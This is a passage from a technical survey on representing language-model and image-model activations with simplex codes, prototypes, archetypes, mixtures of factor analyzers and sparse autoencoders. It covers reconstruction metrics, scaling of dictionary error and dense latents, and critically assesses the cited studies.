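A sparse code treats each atom as a direction along which an activation can extend any distance. When the coefficients behave like a softmax, they form a simplex code, which takes a weighted average of the atoms. Each atom is then a location, and the coefficients describe where the activation lies among them. Atoms used this way are usually called prototypes.

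### Dividing a total of one

The three atoms from the previous section can serve as prototypes: p₁ = (1, 0), p₂ = (0, 1) and p₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Let the activation be x = (0.5, 0.5), and let each prototype's score be

s_i = −λ‖x − p_i‖²

where λ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The squared distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so with λ = 5 the scores are −2.5, −2.5 and −0.5. There are several ways to turn them into coefficients.

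K-means gives everything to the nearest prototype, which makes the code one-hot: (0, 0, 1).

Softmax sets z_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j), which gives about (0.11, 0.11, 0.79). No coefficient is ever exactly zero.

Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

z_i = max(0, s_i − τ)

It sets τ so that the coefficients sum to one. Here τ = −1.5 and the code is (0, 0, 1). With λ = 1, the scores are closer together, τ is −0.7, and the code is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). As λ grows, the first two coefficients shrink, reaching zero at λ = 2.5. So λ controls how sparse the code is, but the number of active prototypes can differ from one activation to the next.

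Mixture models reach the softmax by another route. They assume that each activation comes from one of several Gaussian clouds, where cloud k has a centre, a spread and a share π_k of the data. The responsibility of cloud k for x is the probability that x came from it:

R_k(x) = π_k N_k(x) / Σ_j π_j N_j(x)

where N_k(x) is the cloud's density at x. This is a softmax whose scores are log π_k + log N_k(x). If the clouds are round and have equal shares and the same variance σ² in every direction, the log density is −‖x − p_k‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The softmax code above therefore equals the responsibilities of three round clouds with a variance of 0.1. As the variance shrinks towards zero, the responsibilities approach the one-hot code of k-means.

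None of these rules produces the coefficients (0.5, 0.5, 0), which would reconstruct x exactly. The softmax code reconstructs x as (0.58, 0.74), and the one-hot code as (0.6, 0.8). The scores favour the third prototype because it is closest to x, but the best weights for an average depend on how the prototypes are arranged around x. An encoder that computes its coefficients from distances in a single pass therefore also has an amortisation gap. Training can reduce this gap by moving the prototypes or by learning decoder atoms that differ from the encoder's prototypes.

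### Cones, hulls and points

The gap in the example comes from the encoder. The rule for the coefficients also sets a limit that applies to every encoder, because it determines which points any code can reconstruct.

| Rule | Points it can reach | With the three atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative coefficients | A cone from the origin | Everything between east and north |
| Non-negative, only one active | Rays from the origin | Three rays |
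| Softmax | The inside of the convex hull | The inside of a triangle |
| Sparsemax | The convex hull | The triangle with its edges and corners |
| One-hot | Separate points | The three corners |

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

No simplex code over these prototypes reaches (1.2, 1.6), because its coordinates sum to 2.8 and those of any point in the triangle sum to at most 1.4. The nearest point in the triangle is p₃, with a squared error of 1. A sparse code reconstructs the point by doubling the coefficient of the third atom. With a simplex code, a concept that varies in strength needs at least two prototypes, one for each end of its range.

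This limit depends on where the prototypes are. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proves that simplex codes can reproduce any data built from a non-negative sparse code if one rescales the data and adds a prototype at the origin. Suppose the activation (1.2, 1.6), with the sparse code (0, 0, 2), has the largest coefficient total in the data. Halving every activation turns it into (0.6, 0.8), with the code (0, 0, 1, 0). The activation (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0), with the code (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), where the last 0.5 is the weight on the prototype at the origin. The proof shows that suitable codes exist, but not that training would find them. The largest coefficient total also sets the scale, so one outlier can push all the other activations close to the origin.

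### The concept shapes that each encoder assumes

Hindupur and colleagues use the same geometry to compare whole encoders. An encoder first computes a vector of pre-activations v, and its non-linearity then returns the nearest vector in some permitted set S:

g(v) = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

For ReLU, S contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, it contains those with at most k non-zero entries, and for sparsemax it is the simplex. JumpReLU requires a sum of two projections: a shifted ReLU and an on-off step multiplied by the threshold. In this view, training an SAE solves the sparse coding problem with the extra restriction that the codes must be ones its encoder can return.

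The restriction shapes each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where the latent fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires wherever w·x exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can fire on all examples of a concept and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. TopK compares dot products, and scaling the centred activation by a positive factor does not change their order, so its receptive fields are pyramids with their tips at the centring point. TopK can therefore separate concepts by angle but not by distance from that point. It also gives every concept the same number of latents, which suits concepts that all have the same dimension.

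Some concepts probably violate these assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace while truth lies along one direction. They designed a new encoder, the sparsemax distance encoder or SpaDE, to handle both kinds:

z = sparsemax(s), with s_i = −λ‖x − w_i‖²

The vectors w_i are prototypes, and training adjusts λ along with the other parameters. The loss includes a penalty Σ z_i‖x − w_i‖², which pulls active prototypes towards the data.

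Although SpaDE uses squared distances, it is similar to an ordinary encoder. Each score expands to −λ‖x‖² + 2λw_i·x − λ‖w_i‖². The first term cancels because it is the same for every prototype and sparsemax depends only on differences between scores. The remaining terms are linear in x. SpaDE behaves exactly like a ReLU encoder whose weights and biases change only when the set of active prototypes changes.

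### Testing separability and dimension

The first test used six round clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. The clusters were spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, at distances alternating between 1 and 3. The three outer clusters form a triangle that contains the three inner ones, so any half-plane that includes an inner cluster also includes at least one outer cluster. Hindupur and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE with 128 latents each and measured how well single latents picked out a cluster.

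The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. TopK was mediocre on both, although its single best latent captured the outer cluster well. SpaDE scored 1 on both but sometimes split a cluster into smaller parts. TopK had the lowest reconstruction error when many latents were active, because it learned to use two latents as perpendicular axes for the whole plane. These axes rebuild the points efficiently but give no information about the clusters.

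The second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with the same total variance spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, reaching that level on the six-dimensional cluster at k = 8, for example. The other three kinds of SAE used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters, and at one setting SpaDE's number of active latents almost matched each cluster's dimension. Hindupur and colleagues did not test BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary and so removes the cause of TopK's failure.

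Both tests favour SpaDE because they use round clusters in different places, which its distance-based encoder assumes. The results on real networks matter more. In a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, some SpaDE latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. On DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, SpaDE's best latents matched all ten image classes more closely than the other SAEs' latents did, and matched four perfectly, including French horns and petrol pumps. These dictionaries had only 200 latents for activations with 768 dimensions, so the comparison provides little evidence about the large, overcomplete dictionaries that researchers usually train.

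The concepts in all these tests were mutually exclusive, because a word has one part of speech in a sentence and each picture had one label. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters because sparse codes usually represent several features at once. For example, ten independent yes-or-no properties can occur in 1,024 combinations. A sparse code needs ten atoms to represent them, while a one-hot code needs a prototype for every combination.

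### Sums of weighted averages

One way to keep prototypes without this explosion is to use several simplex codes at once and add the results. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that image networks do something like this. A patch showing a rabbit might combine one average over animals, another over colours and a third over textures.

They build on archetypal analysis, the simplex-code method that Cutler and Breiman published in 1994. Its atoms, called archetypes, are weighted averages of data points. K-means puts its centres in the middle of clusters, but archetypes tend to lie at the edge of the data, because an average can only reach points between them. (Archetypal SAEs constrain their atoms in the same way, but not their coefficients.)

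The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every point that one can get by adding a point of the first to a point of the second. A horizontal line segment plus a vertical one gives a rectangle, for example. The Minkowski representation hypothesis of Fel and colleagues holds that a layer's activation space is a Minkowski sum of convex hulls, each with its own group of archetypes. Only a few groups are active for any one activation x:

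x = Σ_(i in active groups) z_i A_i

where A_i contains the archetypes of group i, and the coefficients in each z_i are non-negative and sum to one.

With a single group, the hypothesis reduces to archetypal analysis. If every group contains only the origin and one other point d, each group contributes d multiplied by a coefficient between zero and one, so the result is a sparse code whose coefficients cannot exceed one. Finding that a sparse dictionary works well would therefore not refute the hypothesis. Fel and colleagues present it as a refinement of the linear representation hypothesis and do not claim that their results contradict that hypothesis.

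**Why attention suggests this.** An attention head computes a value vector v_j for every token in the input. Its output for a given token is

y = Σ_j α_j v_j

where the weights α_j come from a softmax. The output is therefore a weighted average of the value vectors and lies in their convex hull. A linear map moves the corners of a hull but leaves the weights unchanged. An attention block applies such a map to each head's output and adds up the results, so its total lies in a Minkowski sum of hulls, with one hull per head.

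This argument is correct for a single input, but it does not establish the hypothesis. The hypothesis requires a fixed set of archetypes, but the value vectors depend on the image, so the corners of the hull move from one image to the next. The activation also contains the earlier residual stream and what the MLPs have added, neither of which is a weighted average of value vectors. The outputs fill the whole sum only if every head can produce any set of weights, which is impossible when an image has many more tokens than the head's queries have dimensions.

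DINOv2 might also be a special case. Its training objective matches outputs through softmaxes over 128,000 prototypes, which could favor activations arranged around landmarks.

Fel and colleagues applied archetypal analysis to tokens from the last layer of DINOv2, one image at a time, and found that about ten archetypes per image were enough to match the reconstruction error of an SAE with 32,000 atoms. They argue that this is surprising because a random point in a high-dimensional space almost never lies in the convex hull of a few others.

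The comparison favors archetypal analysis. The SAE describes every image with the same atoms, using about eight per token. Archetypal analysis fits ten new archetypes to each image's 261 tokens, then reconstructs those same tokens from them. The archetypes alone contain 7,680 numbers specific to the image, several times the roughly 2,100 coefficients the SAE uses for the same tokens.

A better baseline would be PCA fitted to the same image. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions around their average, so the image's mean plus nine principal components will rebuild the tokens at least as accurately. Fel and colleagues also report that a few principal components explain most of the variation within an image. The ten-archetype result therefore shows mainly that the tokens of one image occupy few dimensions. A test for convexity would measure how much accuracy is lost when reconstructions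 within those dimensions must be weighted averages of the archetypes.

Their other two observations are also weak support. The first is that straight lines between two tokens' activations quickly leave the region where the data lie, while paths that hop between neighbouring data points stay close to it, almost by construction. The straight-line result is awkward for the hypothesis, because a sum of convex sets is itself convex and so contains every straight line between its points. The result fits only if different tokens use different groups of archetypes, or if the data occupy only part of the sum. The second observation is that archetypes fall into blocks that tend to be active together, as separate groups would. Fel and colleagues call all this evidence preliminary and note that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

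Even if the hypothesis is true, a layer's activations do not determine the groups. A rectangle is the sum of a horizontal segment and a vertical one, but we can split the horizontal segment at any point into two shorter ones, so infinitely many sums give the same rectangle. A regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments and also of two triangles that point in opposite directions, so the same activations could come from three groups of two archetypes or two groups of three.

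The general proof describes a convex set X by its support function h(u), which is how far X extends in the direction u. The support function of a sum of convex sets is the sum of their support functions, so splitting X into a sum means splitting h into a sum. Fel and colleagues take any smaller support function s and write h = s + (h − s). The difference h − s is not always the support function of a convex set, but it is when s = αh for any α between zero and one, and this is enough to prove that there are infinitely many decompositions.

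The corners of a single convex hull are unique, so the ambiguity arises only from adding several hulls together. Fel and colleagues conclude that to resolve the ambiguity, researchers would need information from outside the layer, such as the attention weights and activations that produced its output.

### Regions with their own directions

Mixtures of factor analyzers (MFA) combine prototypes with directions in another way. The method dates from 1996, and Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to language models. An MFA divides activation space into K regions. Each region has a centre μ_k, called its centroid, and a matrix W_k whose R columns span a small subspace of directions in which activations vary around the centroid. The model assumes that an activation in region k has the form

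x = μ_k + W_k z_k + noise

where the local coordinates z_k follow a standard Gaussian distribution and can be positive or negative. Each region is then a Gaussian cloud with covariance C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all regions share.

The local subspace removes the limit on which points can be reached. If p₃ is a centroid and its region has the single local direction (0.6, 0.8), then (1.2, 1.6) is the centroid plus one unit of that direction. As with PCA, the method identifies a subspace but not readable axes within it. The individual columns of W_k have no special meaning, because rotating them within their subspace doesn't change the covariance.

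Training minimises the negative log-likelihood

L = −average of log Σ_k π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k)

Training adjusts the model to assign high probability density to the activations that occur. An activation can lie far from a region's centroid along the region's own directions with little loss of density, but even a small distance in any other direction lowers the density sharply. To describe an activation, the model computes each region's responsibility and the local coordinates that best explain the activation. The reconstruction is the average of the regions' own reconstructions, weighted by responsibility. In practice one region usually dominates, so the reconstruction is approximately that region's centroid plus a local offset.

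Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. Each run used 100 million activations and initialised its centroids with k-means. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", in which one local direction favoured sports leagues and another favoured committees and congresses. Others were broad, such as one covering film genres. With more regions, more of them were narrow, especially in Gemma, but Llama's regions remained mostly broad even at 32,000.

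However, a concept can span several regions. A language model judged that 61 per cent of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 per cent with all three. For example, happiness, surprise and other emotions occupied separate but neighbouring regions.

**Reconstruction.** Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately in every setting, but their figures are mixed. The SAEs had lower error on layer 6 of Gemma (0.59, against 0.80 for the largest MFA) and on layer 22 of Llama. On layer 8 of Llama, all three MFAs had errors of about 0.005 or less, compared with 0.023 for the SAE. The largest MFA also had slightly lower error than the SAE on layer 18 of Gemma. K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of an MFA with the same number of regions, so the local directions capture real structure.

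The next test, localisation, measured whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. Researchers exchange that part between two inputs and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. The information was the continent, country or language associated with a place, or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for Gemma and then for Llama. DAS is a supervised method that learns the relevant directions from labelled examples.

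| Information | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 / 74.0 | 71.7 / 70.6 | 85.7 / 81.6 | 84.2 / 81.1 |
| Country | 53.0 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 57.6 | 60.0 / 62.8 | 67.7 / 64.1 |
| Language | 56.0 / 57.0 | 58.9 / 56.8 | 64.0 / 67.3 | 69.7 / 69.1 |
| Answer position | 77.9 / 74.3 | 64.9 / 65.6 | 80.2 / 70.5 | 92.0 / 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on every task. For this comparison, Shafran and colleagues fitted new MFAs, with 25 to 250 regions, to the benchmark's own training examples instead of using the large general-purpose MFAs described above. The SAEs were trained on general text, so some of MFA's advantage may come from the training data.

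It is also unclear how much the regions contributed. A single factor analyzer, which has no separate regions, scored as well as the mixture on the three geographical tasks. On answer position it scored only about 35 per cent, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that local structure matters there. But the single analyzer may have failed because it had too few directions. It had only as many as one region of the mixture, and PCA, which also has no regions, scored 77.9 and 74.3 per cent.

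**Steering.** If a concept is a location, the natural way to steer a model is to move its activation towards that location:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k

With α between zero and one, the activation moves no farther than the centroid. Steering with an SAE usually adds a multiple of an atom, and that multiple has no natural limit. Shafran and colleagues tried both methods on the prompt "I think that", with 250 random centroids or latents per layer and a range of strengths. A language model rated each continuation for fluency and for how well it matched the description of the centroid or latent.

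MFA's median score was about twice that of the SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at Llama's layer 8. The gain came from matching the description more closely, while fluency was slightly lower on average. Using more regions did not consistently help, and simple prompting and a supervised steering method both did better than MFA or SAEs. In a smaller trial on layer 18 of Gemma, moving towards centroids scored 0.24 on average, while adding them as directions scored 0.12. SAE atoms scored slightly higher when added (0.195) than when moved towards (0.177). Centroids led atoms by much less in this trial than the twofold difference in medians suggests.

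The largest reported difference is in how much of a reconstruction people can interpret. Shafran and colleagues divided 50 activations per method into parts, judged whether each part made sense in context, and weighted the parts by length. The interpretable share was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs.

These numbers are not directly comparable because the judges answered different questions. For an SAE latent, a language model decided whether an existing description from a public database fitted the context. For the local part of an MFA, graduate students decided whether the activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that the most distant points lacked. The weighting probably also helps MFA. Its centroids include the average that all activations share, which an SAE stores in its constant b, so a long centroid with a sensible description can account for most of the score.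 The comparison does support the weaker claim that an MFA gives a reader two things to interpret, whereas an SAE gives dozens, many with no obvious connection to the text.

### One region per activation

Exemplar partitioning drops the local directions and returns to a one-hot code. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) builds the dictionary from stored activations, much as ITDA does. Each new activation joins the region of the nearest stored exemplar if it is close enough, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. Rumbelow stresses that the result is not an additive decomposition, so an activation near both A and B is not necessarily their sum.

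The method did well at detecting concepts in AxBench, which tests whether a detector can tell texts containing a named concept from texts without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best exemplar dictionary averaged 0.937 over 500 concepts, compared with 0.911 for the best SAE baseline, and it needed about a thousandth of the training tokens. But the detector measured the cosine similarity between each token's activation and the average of a region's members, so it treated that average as a direction instead of using the one-hot code. The same dictionary scored only 0.832 when the detector used the stored exemplars instead of the averages.

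## How much of a layer's activity does a dictionary capture?

An overcomplete dictionary is limited in what it can rebuild mainly by the rule that only a few atoms may be active at once. Its atoms nearly always span the whole activation space. For a layer with 2,304 dimensions, this takes 2,304 linearly independent atoms, and a dictionary of 16,384 atoms almost certainly contains that many. With no limit on its coefficients, the dictionary could rebuild every activation exactly, and random noise just as well.

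### What a few atoms can reach

With non-negative coefficients, the combinations of any k atoms form a cone of at most k dimensions, and the dictionary can exactly represent only the points in these cones. With 16,384 atoms and k = 50 there are about 10¹⁴⁶ cones, but each has at most 50 dimensions, so together they fill none of the volume of a 2,304-dimensional space. The dictionary can therefore be accurate only if the activations that occur lie close to one of the cones.

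PCA, by contrast, approximates every activation within the same subspace. Suppose each activation is one unit along one of 101 perpendicular directions, all equally common. A dictionary with one atom per direction reconstructs each activation exactly with a single active atom. PCA finds 100 components of equal variance, so 50 of them capture only half the variance. If the activations instead fill a 50-dimensional subspace evenly, 50 principal components reconstruct them exactly, while a dictionary of modest size needs about 50 active atoms per activation to do as well.

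Adding atoms or raising k lets a dictionary capture more of a layer's activity, but at the extremes a low error is uninformative. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could have an atom in every direction, which would give perfect reconstructions but reveal no structure. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as k approaches d. An error figure is therefore hard to interpret without the dictionary's size and L0.

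### Measuring what is lost

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) defines in the standard way:

EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means no error, and 0 means that the reconstructions are no better than always predicting the mean. Some papers divide the error by ‖x‖² instead, which makes the error look smaller when the mean is large. With a mean of squared length 9, a variance of 1 and a squared error of 0.3, the explained variance is 70 per cent, but the error is only 3 per cent of the average squared length.

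Other measures test the effect on the network's output. Researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and compare the predictions. One comparison uses the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The share of loss recovered is

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L)

where L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstructions, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activations. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model, so a high score is easy to get. If the three losses are 2, 2.5 and 12, the SAE recovers 95 per cent, although an increase of 0.5 is a serious loss of ability. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's loss by this measure. But the resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining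 compute.

Cross-entropy can also miss changes, because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the original probability of each token, q is the probability after the replacement, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reconstruction changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the cross-entropy is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

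A dictionary can explain almost all of the variance in a layer's activations and still recover none of the loss. Suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first has a variance of 99 and no effect on the output. The second is +1 when the next token is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and the model uses it to predict the token almost perfectly. A dictionary with two atoms, one for each direction along the first axis, explains 99 per cent of the variance. But its reconstructions always set the second coordinate to zero, so the model gives each answer a probability of one half. It would do the same if the whole activation were zero, so the loss recovered is 0 per cent. Two atoms along the second axis would explain only 1 per cent of the variance but recover all of the loss.

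*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in language models. Some directions hold a substantial part of the residual stream's length but barely affect the output of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each token. A research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), reports a related problem when comparing models of different sizes. At fixed sparsity in the middle layers, larger models had higher activation variance, which inflated the explained variance scores, while the reconstructions preserved the models' behaviour less well. The log is weak evidence because it describes one person's small experiments.

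The measures agree better within a family of similar SAEs. When Gao and colleagues changed only the number of latents, squared error had a power-law relationship with both KL divergence and the increase in cross-entropy. The relationship did not always hold when they changed k after training.

### Training on something other than squared error

An SAE trained on squared error gives priority to directions with high variance. In the two-coordinate example, it would represent the first coordinate before the second. Researchers have tried several other targets:

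| Objective | Training target | What the dictionary favours |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The activation | Directions with high variance, used or not |
| End-to-end | The network's output, usually with the activation as well | Directions that affect the prediction |
| Short fine-tuning | The activation first, then both | High-variance directions, adjusted to protect the prediction |
| Transcoder | A layer's output, given its input | Properties of the input that change what the layer writes |

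Dan Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end training for SAEs in 2024. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, describes their loss as combining KL divergence and squared error. Training on KL divergence alone tends to make the reconstructions worse, because many activations can lead to the same output, so an SAE could score well with activations that the network would never produce.

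End-to-end training takes about four times the usual compute because each step has to run the language model with and without the reconstruction and then send gradients back through it. Researchers also cannot shuffle activations from different documents, or collect activations once and reuse them for many SAEs.

Karvonen got most of the benefit by training on squared error as usual and adding the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5 and 10 per cent of a typical training run. The loss for this stage is

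L = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

For each batch, the weight α on the KL divergence is the squared error divided by that divergence. The two terms then contribute equally to the loss, and the total stays at its earlier scale, so any sparsity penalty keeps the same relative weight. On Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, fine-tuning removed 20 to 50 per cent of the increase in cross-entropy that the reconstructions caused. On Gemma, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160 while taking about half as long, but it did worse at k = 20.

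Much of the error that fine-tuning removes seems to be simple. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights (the product of two very thin matrices) gave more than half of the improvement. Several other small corrections also helped, but combining them added little, so they were probably fixing the same fault. This makes it less likely that fine-tuning discovers many new directions. On SAEBench, a set of tests that includes detecting and editing known concepts, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved on some tests and got worse on others.

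Transcoders change the task itself. A transcoder for an MLP takes the MLP's input x and predicts its output:

ŷ = D ReLU(Wx + c) + b, trained to minimise ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

In a transcoder, the detectors in W belong to the input space and the atoms in D to the output space. If an MLP uses only the second coordinate of the earlier example, a transcoder can ignore the first, however much it varies. Shi and colleagues classify transcoders as functional replacements because transcoders approximate what part of the network computes. But a transcoder's loss is still a squared error, so it gives priority to high-variance directions in the MLP's output, including any that later layers ignore. The transcoder also leaves out anything that bypasses the MLP through the residual stream.

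### How error falls as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. With m latents, k of them active, the squared error as a share of the variance is

L(m, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 50, this simplifies to about 1.68 m^(−0.18) + 0.19. The first term falls by 12 per cent each time m, the number of latents, doubles. Going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million, a factor of 128, lowers the predicted error from 0.39 to 0.27. The second term does not depend on m, so the formula implies that 50 active latents can never explain more than about 81 per cent of the variance. A higher k lowers the second term slowly and makes additional latents more useful. Larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error.

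The floor summarises a slowdown over the dictionary sizes the researchers tested. It cannot be a strict mathematical limit, since an infinitely wide dictionary can reconstruct everything. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which would be much harder for a dictionary to model.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) offer curvature as another explanation in *The Geometric Wall*. They treat a layer's activations as a manifold, a surface that looks flat at close range but may bend. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it. Any k atoms can reconstruct only points in a flat space of at most k dimensions, and a curved surface departs from a flat approximation by an amount that grows with the square of the distance from the point where they touch. Curvature causes error only when the surface bends through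 more dimensions than k atoms can cover. A circle, for example, is curved but lies in a plane, so two active atoms can reconstruct any point on it.

Zaher and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on 150 artificial manifolds in 128 dimensions to separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature. For manifolds of seven or more dimensions, intrinsic dimension accounted for 82 per cent of the differences in how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature for 9 per cent. Curvature accounted for 51 per cent of the differences in the error that remained in the widest dictionaries, and intrinsic dimension for 23 per cent. The SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly.

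They also fitted scaling laws to 844 published SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The benefit of extra width varied a lot between layers, so the GPT-4 formula cannot be applied unchanged to other layers. Measurements of a layer's geometry predicted this benefit better than its depth did, even for blocks of layers left out of the fit. But most layers had SAEs of only two widths, and only six had enough widths to estimate a floor. The floors were higher in layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension, but these properties tend to rise together in real models, so six layers are too few to separate their effects.

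A larger dictionary can have a lower error without finding more features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features, where the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If every feature is either present or absent, each needs one latent, and extra latents go to increasingly rare features. But a feature that varies continuously, such as a position on a circle, can use many latents, each covering a small arc. Suppose the loss on such a feature falls in proportion to n^(−β) when n latents represent it. If β is smaller than α, minimizing the total loss means continuing to add latents to common features, and the number of features that N latents find grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many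 latents find five times as many features. In one simulation, a single continuous feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in real SAEs depends on the shape of the features, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. On artificial hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and on higher-dimensional spheres the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped benefiting after about two latents per dimension. The researchers consider this second case more realistic because features probably vary in intensity. If many latents shared a small surface, many atoms should be almost parallel to their nearest neighbour, but the researchers found few such atoms in a layer of Gemma 2 2B.

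### What the error contains

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that much of an SAE's error can be predicted from the activation, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear function of the activation x predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector x − x̂, and another predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

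Shrinkage explains only part of this. The reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short, but the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5. If shrinkage were the only cause, the two would point in the same direction. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

No linear function of x predicts the rest of the error. In the middle layers of Gemma, at a fixed L0, this nonlinear part stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew more than tenfold, so the improvement from extra width came from the linear part. To see whether the nonlinear part contained features that the SAE had not yet learned, the researchers trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage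 points less interpretable in an automated test. These modest differences support the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features, but not that it contains none.

The nonlinear error also damages the model's predictions. Adding either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the damage roughly in proportion to that part's size. Gradient pursuit, a better encoder, lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent with the same atoms, but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

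SAE errors can change a model's output more than random errors of the same size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced each activation in GPT-2 small with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence. But random points are a weak baseline, because a random direction in 768 dimensions has much of its length in directions where activations barely vary, and later layers may be insensitive to those. Engels and colleagues cite later experiments by Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Daniel Lee, who instead moved activations in the direction of the difference between two real ones. SAE errors did no more damage than these changes, which suggests that they are about as harmful as other changes along directions the network uses.

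### Latents that fire all the time

Some of a layer's activity may not be sparse. Most SAEs contain dense latents, which fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these were an artifact of training. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B by removing the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. So the dense latents depend on something in the activations.

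Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite atoms. Coefficients cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to describe a quantity that varies in both directions along a line, whereas PCA would use one component.

Sun and colleagues identified several roles for dense latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context. Others, in the early layers, fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Near the output, 21 latents promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair of latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, but the next few components have no such pairs.

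Another group of latents lies in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Removing one pair of these latents made the model's predictions more confident, and most of this effect disappeared when the researchers froze the scaling in the final normalisation step. That step divides the activation by its size, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks all the others and makes the predictions less certain.

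These categories cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are mixtures of sparse features. Even when dense latents span the right subspace, their individual directions may not match the ones the network uses. These latents fire together so often that parts of one latent's atom can shift to another's without affecting the reconstruction.

### Layers of different dimension

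How many dimensions a dictionary has to cover depends on where in the network the activations come from. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this using the effective rank. It takes the standard deviation of the activations along each principal component, divides these values by their sum to get shares p_i, and computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

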